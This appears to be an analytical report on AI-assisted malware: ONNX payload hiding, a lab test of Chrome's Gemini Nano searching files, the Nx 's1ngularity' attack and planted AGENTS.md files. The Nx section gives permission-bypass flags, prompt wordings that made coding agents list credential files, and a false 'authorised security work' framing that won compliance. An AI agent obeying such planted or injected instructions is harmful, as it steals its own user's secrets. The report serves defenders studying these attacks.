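ONNX Runtime treats a model's metadata as text and its weights as numbers to calculate with, even if some of the weights contain pieces of a program. For the program to run, separate software called a loader has to collect the pieces, put them in order and start the result. The loader has to come from the attacker and already be running on the victim's machine. Hiding a payload in a model file may help it get past inspection, but doesn't give the attacker a way into the machine.

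Codekeeper's *Hackers Can Now Hide Malware Inside AI Files on Windows* presents the work as an attack that exploits Windows' built-in AI features. Those features do help the attacker, because a loader that opens the file through Microsoft's library doesn't need its own code for reading ONNX, and an application that opens a model with that library looks normal. But the attacker brings the model file. Only the library was already on the system, and it works as designed. The technique is therefore closer to smuggling in malware than to the usual kind of living off the land.

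ONNX Runtime lets developers add their own code as a custom operator, an operation that the runtime lacks. But that code is in a separate library, which the application also has to load. OffSecML, a wiki about attacks on machine-learning systems, describes a proof of concept in which a custom operator created files on the target machine. It rates the method as difficult to deploy remotely. An attacker might also find a bug in the runtime that lets a malformed file run code, but that would be an ordinary software vulnerability, and hiding bytes in a valid model doesn't create one.

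*Loading Models, Launching Shells*, a conference talk abstract on InfoconDB, seems to contradict this. It lists ONNX among several formats that can lead to code execution through the default behaviour of common machine-learning libraries, with no exploit or unsafe setting. However, the libraries it names are Python packages such as onnx and numpy, not Windows ML, and it doesn't explain how the attack works for ONNX. Misleading file names may explain some cases. OffSecML noted in January 2024 that a file ending in .onnx can contain pickle data, Python's format for saved objects. That data can run code if an application opens the file with the loading function of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, instead of the one for ONNX. A program that reads the file as ONNX doesn't have that particular problem.

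### What "trusted" means

Descriptions of hxr1's work rely heavily on the word "trusted", which can mean that a file is digitally signed or that security software treats it as safe. daily.dev states that Microsoft signs the model files, apparently confusing the files with the libraries that read them. Microsoft's signature on ONNX Runtime doesn't cover a model that arrives by email, just as its signature on Word doesn't cover the documents people open in Word.

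A valid signature doesn't prove that a program is harmless. TrendAI describes a campaign, EvilAI, whose operators disguised malware as productivity or AI tools and gave it valid digital signatures. The malware infected organisations in manufacturing, government and healthcare and stole data from their browsers. According to an early version of Microsoft's *Phi Silica in the Windows App SDK*, the company planned to extend access to the Phi Silica model to signed applications, so that any program able to use it would have gone through malware scans. Such a rule would keep out careless attackers, but a signature requirement alone would not have stopped EvilAI.

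Attackers also misuse programs that Microsoft really did sign. Blue Team Cool Team, a personal security blog, analysed malware that came with a genuine but renamed copy of Microsoft's OneDrive launcher. The launcher loaded the attackers' malicious library, which decrypted a file containing encrypted data in 577 PNG-style blocks. The image format served the same purpose as ONNX in hxr1's demonstration. The blog's author could not recover the final payload, but the attackers still needed their own code to unpack the data, which left a malicious library that defenders could find.

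There is less evidence about how security software treats ONNX files. OffSeq's *LotL Attack Hides Malware in Windows Native AI Stack*, an AI-generated analysis, claims that many EDR tools don't yet fully examine AI file formats, and daily.dev also reports that the files evade many of them. Neither names a product or gives a detection rate. The claim is plausible, because a scanner needs special code to parse a model file, and bytes hidden in the weights look much like ordinary numbers. But a scanner that can't parse a file may still apply other checks to it, and a loader that starts unfamiliar code in memory looks the same to EDR software whether the code came from a model or a picture.

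The defences that daily.dev lists include pattern-matching rules for model files and application allowlists. The rules could catch a long encoded string in the metadata but would probably miss a payload scattered through the weights. Allowlists can block the program that loads the payload, wherever the payload is hidden, unless that program is already on the list.

The evidence that this technique has been used in a real attack is weak. The security company Aviatrix describes a "campaign" in early 2024 that hid malware in files for Windows' AI software, but its summary identifies no victim or attacker, and the other accounts describe a researcher's demonstration. The closest confirmed case involved a different model format, GGUF. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found a Windows trojan at the end of model files, and it also needed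 a separate command to unpack it. No similar case has been confirmed for Dreadnode's technique, and no public report describes an intruder using Windows ML or Phi Silica to direct a real attack.

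## Chrome's built-in Gemini Nano model as an intruder's assistant

Google's Chrome browser offers its small built-in model, Gemini Nano, to any web page, so a program that can control the browser can use the model too. Microsoft's Phi Silica, by contrast, requires identity checks and an unlock token. In November 2026, Fleshman and Lucas published tests of how useful Gemini Nano would be to an intruder who already has an ordinary user's rights on a computer. They had the model carry out a staged operation on a single laptop in a laboratory.

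### The model Chrome downloads

Gemini Nano accepts text, images and audio, and answers in text. Google opened the Prompt API, a set of JavaScript functions for using the model, to browser extensions in June 2025 and to web pages with Chrome 148 in May 2026. Bogadi (2026) announced the release to web pages in *Intent to Ship* and argued that a model supplied by the browser uses less bandwidth and disk space than separate models supplied by each site. Microsoft's Edge has the same API with a different model. But Edge engineer Alex Russell wrote in the discussion under Bogadi's announcement that Edge would switch the API off for now, because he doubted that sites would work equally well with different models.

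According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a site first uses the API, not when the browser is installed. The computer needs at least 22 gigabytes of free disk space, and either a graphics card with more than 4 gigabytes of memory, or 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and four processor cores. Google (2025) added the processor-only option in October 2025, which made many office laptops eligible. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the graphics card and then picks a variant with about 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. It deletes the model if the disk fills up, or if the computer goes 30 days without meeting other conditions, which may include recent use.

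An intruder can't count on a computer having Gemini Nano, but it may be there without the owner knowing. Android Authority reported that Chrome's automatic download of the model confused and annoyed some users in the spring of 2026. If the model is missing, an intruder might try to make Chrome download it. Chrome starts a session with the model only if the user has recently interacted with the page, according to the *Prompt API* page on MDN, a reference site for web developers. Fleshman and Lucas found that this check doesn't ensure the user has consented to the download.

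### How a script uses the browser's model

Chrome lets a web page send text to Gemini Nano but stops the page from reading the user's disk. Fleshman and Lucas instead used a script, which can read every file that the user can. The script passed the files' contents to the model through Chrome and collected the answers. They needed only the scripting languages that come with the operating system, so an attacker would not have to install an AI library or a runtime.

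One version of their harness controlled Chrome through its debugging interface, which developers use to test websites automatically. For simple analysis, a script can ask the model one question about each file, such as whether it contains a password. For longer tasks, the script runs the loop of tool calls described earlier.

### How accurate the model was

Fleshman and Lucas tested the model on four kinds of work. Their measures include recall, the share of files containing credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets) that the model finds, and precision, the share of the files it flags that contain credentials. A model that flagged every file would have perfect recall but very poor precision. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

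| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find files that contain credentials | CredData, a research dataset from Samsung | Recall 0.93; precision 0.90 against ordinary files, 0.65 against decoys |
| Find personal data in email | Messages from the Enron corpus | F1 of 0.92 |
| Classify images | Imagenette, which has ten classes | 98.0% correct |
| Call tools | 840 trials | 86% correct |

If 100 files contained credentials, the model would find 93. If those files were mixed with ordinary ones, it would also flag about 10 harmless files. If they were instead mixed with decoys, which resemble credential files but hold no real secret, it would flag about 50 of the decoys. The decoy figure probably better reflects a software developer's computer, where sample configuration files and documentation contain many placeholder passwords.

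Precision also depends on how common credentials are. Suppose the model finds 19 of every 20 files that contain credentials but wrongly flags one ordinary file in ten. In a test where half the files contain credentials, its precision would be about 0.90. In a folder of 10,000 files where only 20 do, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with 19 real finds. An intruder would still have far fewer files to check, but only about 2% of them would contain credentials.

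The email result has a different weakness, because an automatic detector, not a person, labelled the personal data in the test emails. These were real messages from the Enron corpus. The F1 score therefore measures how often Gemini Nano agreed with another model. If both missed a telephone number, the test counted no error, and if only Gemini Nano found it, the test counted a mistake. The score shows that Gemini Nano is about as useful as a specialised detector for this job, but not how much personal data either of them overlooks.

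Imagenette is an easy test. Its creator chose ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, from a much larger image collection. A score of 98% shows that the model can process images reliably through the browser. It is weaker evidence that the model could pick out a photographed passport among a thousand holiday pictures, or read a password on a sticky note.

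Accurate tool calls matter most for an agent, because one wrong call can spoil everything after it. A model that got each call right 86% of the time and couldn't retry would get all four calls right in a four-call task only about 55% of the time. A harness reduces this problem by returning error messages so the model can try again, but some mistakes, such as opening the wrong document, produce no error.

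### The simulated operation

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in one task. The model had to read a password from a webcam image and use it to unlock an encrypted archive. It then had to find a private key (a secret file that can prove someone's identity to a server) in the archive and put it where an intruder could copy it out. Nobody touched the computer during a run, and the operation ended before anything left the machine.

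The model succeeded in 60% of runs when the researchers gave it only the goal, and in 41 of 50 runs (82%) when they also gave it a numbered plan. With only 50 runs, the true rate with a plan could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Still, the failure rate fell from 40% to 18%, so more than half of the failures seem to have come from working out what to do next. The rest came from carrying out steps that the researchers had spelled out. Fleshman and Lucas concluded that the model executes plans better than it makes them.

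Gemini Nano's small context window probably makes planning harder. It holds 9,216 tokens, roughly 7,000 English words, which must cover the model's instructions, the list of tools, and every earlier action and result. One long directory listing or log file can use up much of it. According to Google's documentation, when the window is full, Chrome removes the oldest exchanges but keeps the instructions set at the start of the conversation. In a long run, the model could therefore lose a password it read in an early step before using it, and would then have to repeat the step or guess.

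The better score with a plan also overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker. A plan that starts with a webcam image and continues with an archive assumes that someone already knows the computer contains both, so an intruder on an unfamiliar computer would have to explore it first. Once the steps are known, an ordinary script can do most of them, such as opening the archive and copying a file. The model is needed only for steps that require interpretation, such as reading the picture or picking out the important file.

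The open goal is closer to what an intruder would want from an autonomous assistant, but 60% is probably also too high an estimate of how well the model would do in a real intrusion. The researchers built a scenario in which the password was visible, opened the archive and led to something valuable. Real computers contain archives whose passwords aren't on the disk, and many files that are useless to an intruder. A model that plans poorly would lose more time on these than it did in the staged scenario.

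### How well the activity hides

Like other local models, Gemini Nano runs without network traffic. But Chrome has to download the model if it isn't already on the computer, and the intruder still has to get stolen data off it.

The harness was less well hidden. Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, flagged a version with more features because its ability to take screenshots and move the mouse made it resemble PowerShell Empire, a well-known post-exploitation kit. Defender did not flag the smaller harness that Fleshman and Lucas used for the simulated operation.

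Defender apparently reacted to the screenshots and mouse control, not to the use of a language model, so the alert is no evidence that it can recognise this technique. The smaller harness escaped one antivirus product on one laptop, which is weak evidence that it would go unnoticed at a company whose staff examine EDR alerts. There, a script that starts a browser and reads many files could attract attention by itself. Fleshman and Lucas propose several such signs for defenders to look for, but had not checked them against logs from a working organisation.

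### Why Google declined to fix it

On 10 November 2026, Fleshman reported to Google that the check before the download was inadequate, and that Chrome did not tie a downloaded model to the profile that had downloaded it. A profile holds one user's settings, history and saved logins. Google marked the report "Won't Fix". The report is not public, but Fleshman and Lucas link the decision to Chrome's threat model, which excludes attacks by code already running as the user.

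The developers explain this rule in the *Chrome Security FAQ* of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. They reason that no application can defend itself against someone who can run software as the user, because that person can replace the browser's files, change its settings and read all of the user's data. The same applies to a remote attacker who has malware on the machine. The FAQ also describes the safety measures on Chrome's AI features as useful but not a security boundary, so persuading the model to help with something harmful would not count as a vulnerability either.

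Google has applied the rule to more serious cases than this one. According to Chromium's *Security FAQ*, a malicious program that adds an extension to the user's browser does not expose a security bug in Chrome, although an extension can do a lot of damage. In *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, Microsoft's Edge team also lists local attacks among the reports that do not earn a reward. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, researchers should show how web content, or a web page that has already broken through part of the browser's protection, could exploit a bug, whereas the script in this experiment starts outside the browser.

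Google has nevertheless hardened Chrome against malware that is already on the computer. In *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, Harris (2025) reports that more attackers were using Chrome's debugging interface to steal cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. From version 136, Chrome no longer allows debugging of the folder where it normally keeps the user's data. Harris claimed only that this would make the attacks harder, not that it would stop them all.

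In 2026 Google went further. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, concede that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies, so their system keeps a secret key in a security chip inside the computer. Websites that support it issue only short-lived cookies and renew them only when Chrome proves that it has the key. A cookie copied to another computer therefore soon stops working. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft where an early version was in use.

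The threat model therefore tells researchers what Google will treat as a vulnerability, but it has not stopped Google from adding defenses against local malware. Fleshman and Lucas can reasonably ask for similar defenses for Gemini Nano, and they say browser makers could do what they suggest without changing the threat model. But cookie theft was a more urgent problem, because criminals were already stealing cookies in large numbers and a stolen cookie opens the victim's accounts from anywhere. Fleshman and Lucas demonstrated their technique in a laboratory, and it gives the attacker a tool rather than access to an account. The security chip wouldn't help here either, because it protects against a thief using the cookie on a different computer, and an intruder uses Gemini Nano on the victim's own.

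### What the model adds for someone who can read every file

Google's reasoning is strongest on access, because Gemini Nano doesn't let an intruder read any files they couldn't already read. The model is also a poor choice for some searches. Many credentials have a recognisable format, and an ordinary search program can find them in seconds. CredData's labels follow those of CredSweeper, an existing program for finding credentials. The detector that labelled the Enron emails has about 350 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the smaller Gemini Nano variant. An intruder could bring such a detector along, although any extra file carries some risk of discovery.

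The model is more useful when the information sought has no fixed pattern. A password may appear mid-sentence in someone's meeting notes, or on a whiteboard in a photograph. An intruder may want every document about a planned merger, whatever words it uses. Ordinary searches handle these cases badly, whereas Gemini Nano can process both text and images.

Fleshman and Lucas argue that the model lets an intruder search a victim's data much faster. That seems right compared with reading by hand, but it is less clear for a whole disk. If the model took five seconds per file, 10,000 files would keep a laptop busy for about 14 hours, and the owner might notice the fan or the slowdown. The model is most useful for a few hundred promising files, or on a network where defenders closely watch outgoing transfers. An intruder who can copy those files out unnoticed would do better to use a stronger model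 elsewhere, with a longer context window and fewer errors.

An intruder with more time or more freedom to send data could therefore do without the model, which supports Google's decision not to call its misuse a vulnerability. Whether Chrome should make that misuse easier to see is still an open question, because the model saves an intruder work and avoids network traffic, and Google put the software on the machine.

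### The changes the researchers want

Fleshman and Lucas ask browser makers to report use of the model to a company's administrators, including which sites use it and how often. This is probably their most useful proposal, because a record sent elsewhere immediately is harder to erase than a log on the victim's computer. Malware running as the user could try to block the reports, and Chromium's developers say that a user who gets around a company's browser policies has generally not found a security bug. But most records that a computer keeps about itself have the same weakness, and companies collect them anyway. The reports would also have to cover newly created profiles, as Chrome's policy for disabling the built-in AI functions already does. They would not help people at home, who have no administrator to read them.

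The second proposal is a visible sign when the model is running, like the one browsers show when a site uses the camera or microphone. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* already recommends "obvious indications that model output is being used", but that passage is about people who might trust a wrong summary or letter, not hidden use by another program. A sign in the browser window would help someone notice a website that uses the model without asking. It would do less against an intruder, who can run Chrome without showing a window or wait until the user has left. To avoid this, the operating system would have to display the sign. If many sites used the model for ordinary purposes, people would probably stop paying attention to the sign.

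The researchers also want Chrome to bind a downloaded model to the profile that downloaded it. Since the 2025 change, a program that uses the debugging interface can't work in the user's normal data folder. If the model were available only there, such a program would have to download its own copy of several gigabytes, which would give someone another chance to notice. The protection would be incomplete, because Fleshman and Lucas also found a way to use the model without the debugging interface. According to Chromium's guidelines, Chrome also can't hide a model's weights from the people whose computers it runs on. Binding would also weaken one of the reasons Bogadi gave for a built-in model, since a computer with several profiles might have to download or store the same file more than once.

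## The Nx attack: malware that gave orders to developers' coding agents

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of the build tool Nx. Once installed, these versions started the coding agents on the victim's machine and had them look for files worth stealing. Unlike the Gemini Nano operation that Fleshman and Lucas staged on a single laptop, the Nx attack had real victims and exposed the secrets of more than a thousand developers. Many accounts call it "s1ngularity", after the name the attackers gave the repositories where they put the stolen data.

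### How the attackers got the right to publish

Nx's developers keep its source code on GitHub and publish finished versions through npm. GitHub can run workflows, which are scripts that start automatically in response to events such as a stranger proposing a change to the code. On 21 August the team added a workflow that checked the titles of these proposals, according to the team's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces. The workflow pasted each title into a shell command, so the shell would run any code that anyone put in a title. It also had permission to change the Nx repository, no matter who made the proposal.

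Someone described the flaw on X the same evening, and the team removed the workflow the next day, but older branches of the repository still contained it. On 24 August an attacker submitted a proposal, apparently against one of those branches, and used the permissions to start the workflow that publishes Nx. That workflow held the npm token, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions. The attacker had altered one of its scripts to send the token to an outside address.

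The team had thought the first workflow was fairly harmless because it had no secrets of its own. In *S1ngularity*, the team's review of the incident, Strumpflohner names two settings that connected that workflow to the token. The repository still had GitHub's old default, which gave every workflow permission to write as well as read, and other programs could start the publishing workflow.

The attackers published the first malicious version at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Within about two hours they had released 19 versions of eight packages, including eight of Nx itself. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 00:30, a member of the Nx team noticed at 01:58, and npm removed the malicious versions of Nx at 02:44, 4 hours and 12 minutes after the first release. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), written for the security company StepSecurity, gives just over five hours, roughly the time until the team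 cut off the compromised account. Two less popular packages stayed up until the next morning.

Genuine Nx releases carried a signed record of where the team had built them, and the malicious ones did not. But npm installs packages even if they lack this record, so its absence helped the team investigate but did not stop anyone from installing the malicious releases.

### What the script did

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. Some victims never chose to install Nx. The Nx team's extension for the VS Code editor, Nx Console, fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the malicious script.

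Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) describe the script in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The script stopped immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it used ordinary code to take the login token kept by GitHub's command-line program, the npm settings file, which may contain a publishing token, and all the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It also ran any coding agents it found. It then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there. If the victim wasn't logged in to GitHub's program, the upload could fail, leaving the stolen data on the machine.

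The attackers therefore needed no server to receive the data. As in other LOTL attacks, they used a legitimate program and the victim's own account, but anyone who knew the repository name could read the results. The script also added a shutdown command to the files that a terminal reads when it opens, so each new terminal tried to turn the computer off. It is unclear what the attackers gained from this, since it alerted victims that something was wrong.

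### What it asked of the agents

The script checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one in permission-bypass mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user to approve each step, and gave it a written request. Kurmi advises victims to search their command history for the options that turn this mode on: `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for Claude, `--yolo` for Gemini and `--trust-all-tools` for Amazon Q.

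The script prompted the agent to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and write their locations to /tmp/inventory.txt. The script itself then opened each file on the list and added the contents to the upload. As in the Oak Ridge experiment, the model got a small task that administrators and developers also perform, although the first version of the request named cryptocurrency wallets and private keys, which made its purpose fairly obvious.

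The developer has already installed the coding agent and logged in, so the malware needs no model or API key of its own, and the victim pays for the requests. The agent also runs with the developer's rights. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese summary of an analysis that the software company Docker published in July 2026, explains that the script therefore needed no exploit or higher privileges. Docker considers the underlying problem to be that an agent holds all of the developer's access and cannot switch to an identity with less. Coding agents also normally read many files, so the search may not stand out. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, calls the method an evolution of living off the land.

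The script already had the same rights as the coding agents, so it could have searched the disk itself. The first request listed the folders to search and the file names to look for, which is most of what a programmer would need to write the search as ordinary code. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty gave that request to Gemini on a Mac, and Gemini ran the standard `find` program. The command failed because the Mac version lacks two of the options Gemini had used, so Gemini corrected it and ran it again. This ability to adapt meant the attackers didn't need to know each system's details, but it helped only a little in a search for known file names.

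### What the agents found

Researchers could use the public repositories to compare what the agents contributed with what the ordinary code stole. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, draws on data the company collected from more than a thousand victims. The script used the agents' lists to upload more than 20,000 files from 225 users. Those files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz found no successful theft of cryptocurrency through them, although the attackers had first asked for wallets.

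Wiz reports over 2,000 unique, verified secrets in the attack, so the agents supplied less than 5% of them. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted about 1,100 secrets that were still valid. By that count, the agents' share could be somewhat higher, but it would still be below 10%. The ordinary code also took the most valuable item, the GitHub token. Every victim whose data appeared on GitHub had lost one, because the script needed it to create the repository.

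A few dozen cloud keys can do great damage to the companies that own them, so the agents' contribution mattered to those victims. But the attacker would have stolen almost as much without the agents.

### Why most of the agents failed

The agent step could succeed only if the victim had a working agent, the agent accepted the request, and its search reached the right folders. Wiz found failures at each of these points. About half the victims had at least one of the three agents. Most of those had Claude, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some agents couldn't start because the account had run out of credit or the login no longer worked. Some copies of Claude required the user's approval before entering bypass mode.

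Permission-bypass mode stops the agent from asking the user for approval, but the model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, and limits on which folders the agent can use may remain. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Wiz saw similar behaviour in Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, and fewer refusals from Gemini, though Gemini's default folder limit stopped almost a quarter of its requests. In many other cases, with all three agents, the search covered only the folder where npm had installed Nx, and the script uploaded 14 or 15 of Nx's own harmless files.

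GitGuardian, which specialises in finding leaked secrets, found an agent on 33% of the affected systems, compared with Wiz's half. It identified 366 systems where the script had tried to use an agent, and 95 of these, or 26%, produced the list of files, a rate similar to Wiz's. GitGuardian suspects that many of the other agents refused, and some had said outright that the request looked like credential theft. Wiz's findings suggest that lack of account credit, failed logins and folder limits also caused many of the 271 failures.

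Wiz also says that the agents succeeded in "under a quarter of cases", but this probably isn't comparable to GitGuardian's similar figure. Wiz's 250 cases with uploaded files came from a sample of over a thousand, so its figure seems to include victims who had no agent at all. Calculated that way, GitGuardian's rate would be about 9%. The two companies may have collected different repositories or defined success differently, but neither explains the difference.

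#### Four versions of the request

The attackers changed the request during the attack. McCarty examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four wordings, released within a little over two hours. He then tried each wording on a lab Mac, with Claude and Gemini in permission-bypass mode. The table shows his estimates of how often each wording worked.

| What the request asked the agent to list | Claude | Gemini |
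|---|---|---|
| Wallets, keys and similar secrets in named folders | 0% | 100% |
| Text files of any kind that might be of interest | 100% | 50% |
| Text and configuration files | 20% | 0% |
| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are rough. The 20% comes from ten runs, and the 50% for Gemini's last request comes from about five, two of which produced the file. Most of the others come from a few attempts, and McCarty doesn't say how many. He also rates Claude's last result at 50%, although he says it found 89 files every time it ran.

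In McCarty's test, Claude refused the first request every time, which fits the refusals on victims' machines. The attackers had reworded the second request to claim that the search was authorised security work. According to Wiz, this claim led agents to refuse, but McCarty's copy of Claude complied every time. The victims had different settings and perhaps different model versions, and a model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so McCarty's test on one machine can't show which result was typical.

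A "success" in the table also doesn't mean that the agent found anything useful. In its best-known run, Claude listed 181,071 files, too many to narrow the search much. Its summary of the search named system folders such as /usr and /etc but not the user's home folder, where developers' keys usually are. The third request mostly failed because the agents looked only in the current folder, which was empty in McCarty's test. On a victim's machine, the current folder would often have been Nx's own, which probably explains the harmless Nx files that Wiz found.

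McCarty concluded that the attackers were testing their requests on real victims. The attackers could have learned quickly from these tests, because the script uploaded the agents' replies along with everything else. Gooding and colleagues noticed another sign of tuning. Some versions allowed the agents ten times as much output and ten times as long to finish as others did, perhaps because some agents wrote long replies.

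The refusals stopped a good share of the requests to the most common agent, and GitGuardian calls them a possibly unintended but valuable security control. But each refusal blocked only the search for extra files. The script took the GitHub token without the agent's help and still uploaded the other data it had collected. Organisations can get firmer protection by forbidding permission-bypass modes in their settings, which also works when the model would have complied.

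### How many people lost secrets

Counts of the damage differ because researchers counted different things on different days, while GitHub was taking the repositories offline. The table covers the first theft and the second wave. All dates are in 2025.

| Source and date | First theft, 26–27 August | Second wave, from 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Gooding and colleagues, 27 August | More than 1,000 accounts with a repository of stolen data | |
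| GitGuardian, 27–29 August | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 held at least one secret; 2,349 distinct secrets, about half still valid | 10,767 private repositories made public; 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them, 11,168 valid |
| Wiz, after 31 August | More than 1,700 users; over 2,000 unique, verified secrets | More than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organisations |

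A victim who installed Nx twice could have two repositories, so the number of repositories is not the number of victims. The companies also count secrets differently. GitGuardian's 2,349 includes keys that no longer worked, while Wiz describes its 2,000 as verified. Their totals for the second wave are further apart, and Wiz says its total is a minimum. None of these counts includes people who ran the script but whose data never reached GitHub.

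In the second wave, on 28 August, attackers needed only the stolen GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. Kurmi reports that they also copied organisations' repositories into compromised users' accounts. Wiz saw them connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and work through the repositories with a simple Python script. The second wave exposed code that had never been on the infected computers, along with any passwords in it. A third wave began on 31 August, when attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

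Most of this was possible because the tokens still worked after GitHub hid the repositories that had exposed them, starting on the morning of 27 August. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later, and almost 80% did on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left about 5% working. Wiz also found that over 40% of the leaked npm tokens, almost 100 of them, were still valid when it wrote its analysis. Each might have let someone publish a malicious package, as the attackers had done with Nx.

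### QUIETVAULT and the cloud intrusion by UNC6426

QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer that searches with the victim's own AI tools, is written in JavaScript, targets GitHub and npm tokens, and publishes what it steals in a new GitHub repository, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The Nx script matches this description on every point.

Google later attributed an intrusion into a company's cloud systems to a group it tracks as UNC6426. The intrusion began with a GitHub token that QUIETVAULT had stolen from one developer. The company's Amazon cloud account let its GitHub workflows log in without a password, and UNC6426 used this access to create an administrator role for itself less than three days after the theft. It then copied stored files and destroyed production systems. The script's ordinary code collects tokens of this kind, so the intruders did not need anything that a coding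 agent had found.

### Whether the method spread

Before the Nx attack, someone inserted a prompt with destructive instructions into Amazon Q's editor extension, according to Kurmi. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups that case with LAMEHUG, Nx and PromptLock. Attackers have since taken a strong interest in coding agents, but several of the campaigns investigators have described use them differently.

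In September 2026 Google warned that AI coding tools had become a prime target for attackers (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). Its main example was UNC6780, a criminal group also known as TeamPCP, which has compromised packages on npm and other public registries. The group's malware, DUSTMAKER, steals credentials and places files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants read. According to Techzine, these files direct the assistant to run scripts without the developer noticing. The agent thus starts the malware, possibly long after the first infection, whereas in the Nx attack the malware started the agent.

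SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a similar arrangement in the Miasma worm. Its creators attached one malicious program to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code and Gemini, so that opening a copied project or installing its dependencies could start it. According to Antipov's (2026) *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, SANDWORM_MODE, the npm worm with the disabled Ollama component, spreads through coding assistants using a fake MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, so a fake server gives the agent a tool that the attacker controls. Text planted in a project can steer an agent even when there is no malware on the machine.

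Techzine reports that DUSTMAKER's creators put text about extreme security breaches at the top of their code so that a security scanner built on a language model would refuse to analyse it. In the Nx attack, by contrast, refusals kept the attackers from getting some files.

Other criminals steal the agent's login. Aoki, an infostealer (malware that collects saved passwords and similar data), takes tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026). UNC6780 sells such credentials to other groups. A thief with the token can use the victim's account from another computer, and may reach code repositories and cloud services connected to it. The thief avoids the broken settings and folder limits that interfered with many of the Nx requests, but gets no access to the files on the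 victim's disk.

Attackers have also used an agent's name as a disguise. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code editor extension was available for about 11 hours on the Open VSX extension marketplace. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension gave the attacker a hidden way to log in, and that at most 5,000 users of the Cursor editor were affected. The extension also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys, to show which machines to target first. The Nx attackers wanted coding agents to do similar sorting, but this extension did it with ordinary code.

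These campaigns suggest that attackers have found easier ways to profit from coding agents than asking them to search a disk. One reason is that the agents in the Nx attack were unreliable and found few additional secrets. This reason may weaken as agents improve, because a better agent than those of August 2025 might find a password in a long document that a search for file names would miss.

It is uncertain how many other attackers have copied the Nx method. Researchers could measure how the agents performed only because the script published their output on GitHub. If malware sent the same list to a private server, the evidence would be left on the victim's machine. There, a running coding agent looks like the developer's own work unless someone checks which program started it.

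## Planted instruction files that coding agents obey

The Nx attackers already had malware on a developer's machine when they instructed its coding agents. An attacker without such access can put instructions in a text file and wait for an agent to read them. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, where almost any website can save files.

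### Why an agent follows a text file

Developers write instruction files so they don't have to explain a project again in every session. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in *AGENTS.md speaks UNIX, and you should too*, AGENTS.md covers where to edit, how to check the work and what to preserve. Codex, Cursor and other agents read it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but since September has read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md.

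Codex looks for instruction files in the user's Codex settings folder, the top folder of the project, and any subfolders down to the one where the session started (Vaughan, 2026, *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*). If it can't find a project's top folder, it checks the current folder, according to OpenAI's documentation as summarised in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). The folder where someone starts the agent therefore largely determines whose instructions it receives. Teaching slides from UT Austin tell students to check which folder they are in before starting an agent.

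The harness adds the instruction file to the model's input, and nothing in the file proves who wrote it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents are designed to treat these instructions as trusted context. Prompt Security criticises the AGENTS.md specification for having no security model and not separating documentation from privileged instructions. In an ordinary project this does little harm, because the developer wrote the file or read it before starting work.

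In an article on the Miasma worm, Vaughan (2026) contrasts AGENTS.md with Claude Code's session-start hooks, settings that make the harness run a command whenever a session begins, without any decision by the model. An instruction planted in AGENTS.md has an effect only if the model follows it, and the resulting command then has to pass the agent's approval rules.

### Warnings for programs, none for text

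Browsers usually label the files they download as coming from the internet. When someone opens a downloaded program, Windows and macOS can check for the label and ask for approval. Microsoft Word by default blocks macros, the small programs a document can contain, in labelled documents. Plain text files get no such check, because a text editor only displays them.

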